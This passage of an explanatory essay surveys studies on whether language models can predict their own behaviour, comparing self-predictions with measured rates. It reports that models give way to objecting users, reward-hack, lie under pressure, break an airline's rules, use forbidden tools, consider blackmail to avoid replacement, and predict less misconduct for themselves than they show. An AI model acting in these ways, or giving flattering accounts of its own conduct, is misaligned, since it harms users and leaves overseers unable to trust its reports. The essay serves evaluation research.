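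If a model nearly always says "I would hold" when it answers freely, an "I would cave" written for it by an experimenter may look as foreign to it as the stray word did to Claude. The model might then ignore or correct the answer, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of a sincere "I would cave". Asking the model if it wrote the answer could show whether it noticed the substitution, but the question would have to come after the exam because it would make the model suspicious. Even then, the reply would be another self-report, so it would be suggestive but not conclusive.

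### What could have mattered and what did

The wording of a question about the past can matter more than its timing. A small self-published study, *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 thirty estimation problems that included a misleading figure. For example, one prompt said that some sources put Senegal's population at 54 million. The actual figure is about 18 million. The model had to give its own estimate and, either before or after doing so, list anything in the prompt that "could bias" it.

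Models mentioned the misleading figure almost as often after committing to an estimate (99.4% of runs) as before (100%), although the researchers had predicted that they would mention it less often afterward. They mentioned it even on problems where it had made no measurable difference to their estimates. This is a reasonable answer to the question as worded, since such a figure could bias an estimate even when it hadn't done so.

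In a second experiment, the prompt asked only for things that had "actually changed" the estimate. The models now mentioned the figure in 8.9% of runs when asked before the estimate and 5.0% when asked after it. Part of the fall from the first experiment may come from the scoring, because the model that judged the lists now had to look for a claim of actual influence. The models were still more likely to mention the figure when it seemed to matter, though they left it out in most of those runs. They mentioned it in 42% of the 24 runs where their estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, compared with 4.5% of the other 336.

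An evaluator who asks a model whether pressure from the user "could have" affected its decision may therefore get a "yes" regardless of what happened. "Did it change your decision?" is a better question, but the test covered only two models and one kind of task, so how much better is uncertain. The models also made no promise or prediction about their conduct beforehand, so the test can't show whether doing so would make a model less willing to admit that the pressure had worked.

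Asking about bias may have changed the estimates too. They moved towards the misleading figure by an average of about 10% when the prompt asked only for an estimate, 5% when the model listed possible influences first and 3.5% when it gave its estimate first. When the estimate came first, the list can't have affected it, so any effect must have come from reading the request. The evidence is weak, however. The number of combinations of problem and model that shifted by at least 15% fell from 8 out of 60 to 5 and 4 respectively, which could easily be due to chance.

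## How well advance statements predict conduct

To test how well a model's statements predict its ordinary behaviour, researchers have to measure that behaviour in fresh conversations. Blandfort and Pawar did this with nine evaluations and 12 model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without reasoning.

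Five of the evaluations use questions and short exchanges. They measure how often a model answers exam questions correctly, gives in when a user objects, picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points (reward hacking), treats applicants differently by age, sex or race, and lies under pressure. In the other four, the model acts as an agent with tools. It may work for an airline and face a customer who demands something the rules forbid, or be an office assistant that could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

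### One exam subject

In the test with the objecting user, the model answers 20 law questions, and the user disputes the answers. If Llama-3.3-70B got 16 right and then abandoned 4 of those (invented figures), its measured rate for law would be 4 out of 16, or 25%.

Llama predicts from a description of the situation that it will give way 0% of the time. To get a better-informed prediction, the researchers show it each law question with the user's objection, one at a time, and ask how likely it is to give way. If its 20 answers average 10%, that is its prediction for law. The researchers can also make a prediction without Llama's input by averaging the rates they measured for law in the other models, which might give 30%.

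Repeating this for every subject gives a list of predictions to correlate with the measured rates. Llama's better-informed predictions, made after it read the questions, correlated with its measured rates at 0.20, while the other models' average behaviour correlated with them at 0.37. Someone who had never used Llama could therefore have ranked the subjects by risk better than Llama did by using the other models' average.

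### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The table shows the average correlations over all the models and evaluations.

| What the predictor had to go on | Whose conduct it was asked to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's own | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model's own | 0.19 |
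| The same rates, given to Claude Sonnet 4 | That model's | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model's own | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models' own, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between asking about the model and asking about AI agents was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from asking about the model itself is probably very small.

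The 0.35 figure needs some care because it comes from averaging several models' answers. Averages usually beat individual forecasts, since individual errors partly cancel. In a more direct comparison, each model's answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the answers drew on knowledge of the particular model, the gap should be much wider.

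The 0.53 isn't a fair comparison either, because it requires running the test on other models first. It does show that models tend to fail in the same cases. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants, and present it in the first person.

### How high a correlation could go

Because measured rates vary by chance, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could expect is below 1. This limit is the noise ceiling:

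ceiling = √reliability

Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same rates, which the researchers estimated by simulating repeats of each test. If reliability is 0.64, the highest correlation a predictor could be expected to reach is 0.8, because a perfect predictor's correlation is lowered by the noise in only one measurement. A correlation of 0.24 would then be 30% of that ceiling. In the median case, self-predictions from the exact items reached 27% of the ceiling, so noisy measurement can't explain why they did so poorly. The researchers left out combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5.

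Another possible excuse is that there was little to know. If all models find the same exam subjects hard, a model has no individual pattern to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliable variation that belongs to the particular model:

share = 1 − (r / ceiling)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others. With an r of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the share is 44%. In the real data, the share was about 4% for exam accuracy, so poor self-prediction there is weak evidence about self-knowledge. The share was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, where the models differed greatly, but self-predictions from the exact items still reached only 0.11. That figure is imprecise because it rests on seven conditions per model.

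After the researchers allowed for what other models' behaviour already predicted, self-predictions from the exact items still correlated weakly with behaviour, at 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the tests of discrimination and of giving way to users. It might come from a little self-knowledge, or from details of the items that any careful reader would notice but that the other models' behaviour happened not to reflect. Predictions from a description added nothing reliable.

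### The flattering bias

Models made more favorable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description (95% interval 11 to 19) and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so this finding is less certain than the claims they had fixed in advance.

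Some researchers recommend asking about AI agents in general instead of the model itself, because the answers are less biased and rank situations at least as well. But this mostly replaces errors in one direction with errors in both, and the errors are no smaller on average. Predictions from a description missed the measured rate by an average of 27 points when they were about agents in general and 25 points when they were about the model. For reward hacking, the models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while those about agents in general were 31 points too high.

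Part of the bias seems to come from how models interpret the question. A model asked "would you?" often states a policy ("I would not") and gives a rate of exactly 0, but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In 27% of paired answers to the same item, the model gave 0 for itself and a higher figure for a typical assistant. The reverse happened in 3%.

Models might also be able to predict their own behaviour but not report those predictions. To test this, the researchers borrowed the list experiment from survey research, in which respondents say only how many of several behaviours they would show. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of its rate without anyone having to admit to it. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour, so the method revealed no hidden knowledge. Models predicted less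 misconduct when it was described more clearly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75% from a vague description, and 0% once the prompt explained that this meant choosing wrong answers for points.

### Frontier models

The three frontier models did not clearly predict their own behaviour better than the smaller models did. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the correlation between predictions from a description and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so they could still have a modest advantage. With the exact items, the correlations were 0.36 for frontier models and 0.32 for smaller ones. However, where reasoning helped frontier models predict themselves, it also helped them predict AI agents in general, which suggests that it made them better at reading the items.

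Correlations also miss a frontier model's correct prediction when its behaviour never varies. In PropensityBench, an agent under growing pressure can use a forbidden tool instead of a safe one. All the models predicted that they would never use it. GPT-5.5 never did in the test conditions, so its prediction was perfect, but the researchers had to leave it out of the average because a correlation can't be calculated for constant behaviour. The remaining models used the forbidden tool about 42% of the time despite making the same prediction, so an evaluator who had only the predictions could not have told GPT-5.5 from the others.

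### Predicting a single reply

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned each model on examples of its own replies, then gave it a prompt and asked about one property of the reply it would produce, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option.

The researchers used a cross-prediction test to check whether a model knew anything about itself beyond the examples it was trained on. Models A and B both learned to predict A's replies from the same set of examples. A did better than B, which suggests that A had some knowledge of itself that the examples didn't supply. A's predictions also tracked its new behaviour after the researchers deliberately changed that behaviour with more fine-tuning. The method failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in training.

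One objection is that B may predict A's behaviour less accurately than A does because B imitates A poorly, not because A has access to private information. B was trained differently and sees a limited number of examples. Blandfort and Pawar consider the measured behaviour of many other models a stronger comparison.

A's advantage, if real, may come from partly computing its reply rather than from knowing its own tendencies. When A processes a prompt, it begins the same computation that would produce its reply, and fine-tuning may teach it to report part of the result. B can't do this for A, because B's computation leads to B's reply. Blandfort and Pawar found a hint of such a process when they gave models the exact exam questions and asked them to predict another named model's scores. The predictions correlated at 0.28 with the predictor's own scores and at 0.21 with the named model's. The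 predictors seem to have partly worked through the questions themselves, even though they were asked about another model.

They also repeated the training on four newer models. Accuracy at predicting a single reply to held-out prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6% in Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% in Qwen3-30B. Always giving the most common answer would score about 43%. But the training barely helped either model predict how often it would act in a certain way across many situations. The correlation for predictions from a description rose from 0.18 to 0.19 in Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 in Qwen.

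### Predicting the next answer under pressure

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told a model to answer every question with a fixed phrase, such as "USA", but then inserted up to 50 replies in the model's turns that gave a different phrase, such as "EU". Its next answer could follow either the instruction or the pattern. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to predict which it would follow immediately before it answered.

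Across 13 models, 83.5% of the predictions were correct. For comparison, always predicting that a model would follow the pattern rather than the instruction would have been correct about 73% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of cases. They predicted that they would follow it in only 14.3%, so they underestimated their resistance to the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B was the extreme case, following the instruction in 93.1% of runs but predicting this in only 13.8%. As a result, only 20.6% of its predictions were correct.

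The bias here is unflattering to the model, at least if following instructions counts as good behaviour, possibly because the transcript already contains a run of apparent failures. A model that judged itself by that record, as an outside reader would, would expect to fail again. But the experimenters wrote the record, so it isn't evidence of how the model behaves when it writes its own responses.

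Since the prediction stayed in the conversation, Camassa and Shiller could also measure whether asking for it changed what the models did. Asking lowered instruction-following by only 2.6 percentage points on average across the models, but some models changed much more. Instruction-following fell by 27 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 23 points in GPT-5.2.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted in only 5% of runs that it would follow the instruction, and 90% of its predictions were correct. When it was not asked to predict, it followed the instruction in 41% of runs. If it had followed the instruction that often after predicting, at most 64% of its predictions could have been correct. Much of its apparent self-knowledge therefore came from a change in its behaviour after it was asked, as with the students' "self-erasing" errors in Sherman's experiments.

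GPT-5.2 does not fit that account. It predicted it would follow the instruction only 22% of the time, but asking for the prediction made it do so more often. The question named both options and interrupted the run of identical replies, so it may have worked as a reminder.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models had to predict and how the researchers scored them. In the experiment with the repeated phrase, there were two possible outcomes and the models could see the evidence. Predicting the same outcome every time could score 73% there, but it would score 0 on a measure of correlation across situations. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a single reply to a prompt they could read, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often something would happen over many prompts.

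The researchers offer a hypothesis for why the last task is harder. When a model processes one prompt, it may already compute information about its coming reply, which fine-tuning can teach it to report. A rate over many situations results from many runs, so no single run need contain it. This does not explain why the correlation was only 0.24 for predictions from the exact items, since those also concern one exchange at a time and the researchers do the averaging. Training on single replies did not consistently raise that correlation. Random variation between replies and long interactions with tools may account for some of the difficulty.

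### From questionnaires to agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that statements are even less informative about agents. Inferring an agent's conduct from a model's answers assumes that the answers still apply once the model is placed in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a stream of information. They call this assumption scaffold-generalisation, and list four ways in which acting as an agent differs from answering questions. An agent must pick out the relevant facts from a mass of documents. It builds up its actions from small steps instead of choosing from a list. Its surroundings respond to each step, and its scaffold can make it plan or consult notes.

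Models often change their answers when somebody rewords a question without altering its meaning, and two contradictory answers about the same situation can't both be accurate forecasts. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when acting as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. One scaffold raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this result is less relevant because it shows a change in the model's abilities rather than its tendencies.

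A questionnaire doesn't have to resemble deployment to be useful, as long as its answers correlate with what happens there. Even if agents misbehave more often than their chat answers suggest, the answers could still show which situations are riskier. In a rough check using Blandfort and Pawar's results, the correlation for predictions from a description averaged 0.07 across the four agentic evaluations and 0.02 across the other five. These predictions were almost useless in both settings, so the use of agents can't be the main reason they fail.

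Predictions were somewhat better when the researchers described two situations and asked in which one the model would be more likely to misbehave. The correlation with actual behavior averaged about 0.22 for agentic and other evaluations alike, so the answers can carry some information about agents, but too little to certify that one is safe. When the predictions came from the exact test items, the correlation averaged 0.14 for agentic evaluations and 0.31 for the rest, which fits the critics' argument better. However, in most of the agentic tests the model saw only the start of a long interaction, so missing information may explain part of the gap.

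Making scenarios look more like deployment doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios and recorded what models did in them, instead of asking for predictions. For the evaluation that included blackmail, scenarios written from a bare description predicted the riskier conditions with a correlation of 0.56. When GPT-5.5 could also see the original material, it wrote more realistic email inboxes, but the correlation fell to 0.27. The realistic versions rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. The comparison covers one staged evaluation with seven scored model entries, so it can't show how well either method predicts behavior in ordinary use.

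### Training a model on its own record

If models lack a record of their own behaviour, developers could train them on one. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This gap varies between models, so predicting it requires knowing about the particular model. The researchers fine-tuned four models on the models' own measured answer rates and tested them on question categories left out of the training.

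Training the models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions but also changed that behaviour. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and at 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. To describe itself fully, a model would have to reach a fixed point, where training on a record of its current behaviour no longer changes what it does. Gemma-4-31B came close after one round because the training hardly changed its behaviour.

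A better score after such training doesn't necessarily mean better self-knowledge. On the discrimination test, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, so training had made Llama more typical and easier for anyone to predict. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect self-knowledge. Training on single replies, in the style of Binder and colleagues, produced no gain after the same adjustment. The gains also did not carry over consistently to exam accuracy or giving way to users.

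### Training a model to predict the effect of changes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, train models on the narrower question of whether a particular change to a prompt would change what they do. Their system, CHIVE, collects the training examples automatically. It samples 30 replies to a prompt, and an investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples new replies to see how often the behaviour still occurs, and another model judges how well the results support an explanation of it. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error, apparently because the names of two parameters misled it. If so, renaming them should prevent the error.

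The researchers trained two Qwen models on thousands of claims that an edit to a prompt would change a behaviour, each labelled "yes" or "no" based on measured behaviour. The models became substantially better at judging new claims. They also improved at saying whether removing a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, would change their answer, though the training contained no such hints. The training transferred more broadly than in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, perhaps because the examples were much more varied and each concerned a specific prompt.

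An evaluator could ask such a model "would you still refuse if the user said this was urgent?" and check the answer by editing the prompt. But the improvement may come from learning how prompts affect language models in general. Researchers could test how much of the gain is self-knowledge by training a different model on the same examples and having it predict the Qwen models' behaviour. A predictor can also easily learn a lot from the transcript alone. When Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 tools for reading a model's internal activity, it predicted the effects of edits no better than it did from the transcript.

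### When self-descriptions become training data

Training on what a model says about itself can change its conduct even if nobody intends it to. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts, copes and explains events. They had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, as someone who believed they were worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. For each belief, they then trained a separate version of each of ten open-weight models on about 340 reactions.

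The researchers gave the models a questionnaire about situations, with six replies that each expressed one of the beliefs. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. On the parts that the training had not covered, such as coping and explaining events, models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than the starting rate of 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions did not produce this pattern.

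The training also changed the models' conduct. The researchers gave the models factual questions with "I don't know" as an option. On questions that both versions could answer correctly without that option, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one, across five sets of trained models. The researchers had predicted this effect, and the training data contained no such questions. Models trained as "worthless" were also less likely to state a need of their own. The beliefs about being lovable had no clear effect on conduct.

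Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses, not an experience, but even then the word may be too strong. When they subtracted how likely each questionnaire reply was after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief. The model may mostly have learned to prefer certain kinds of sentence in any context. This explains the "I don't know" answers less easily, though self-doubt expressed in the training data might have made that phrase more likely.

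Presenting the reactions as somebody else's reduced their influence on Llama-3.1-8B but did not remove it. The shift was 22.0 points when the data presented the reactions as the model's own replies, 16.5 when it presented them as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 11.2 when it presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet.

The models learned reactions to events, not forecasts of their own conduct, so the study doesn't show how training a model on transcripts full of "I would never give way" would affect it. The model might give way less often, or it might only become more likely to say that it never does. To find out which, a developer would have to measure how often the model gives way before and after the training, in conversations where nobody asks it whether it would.
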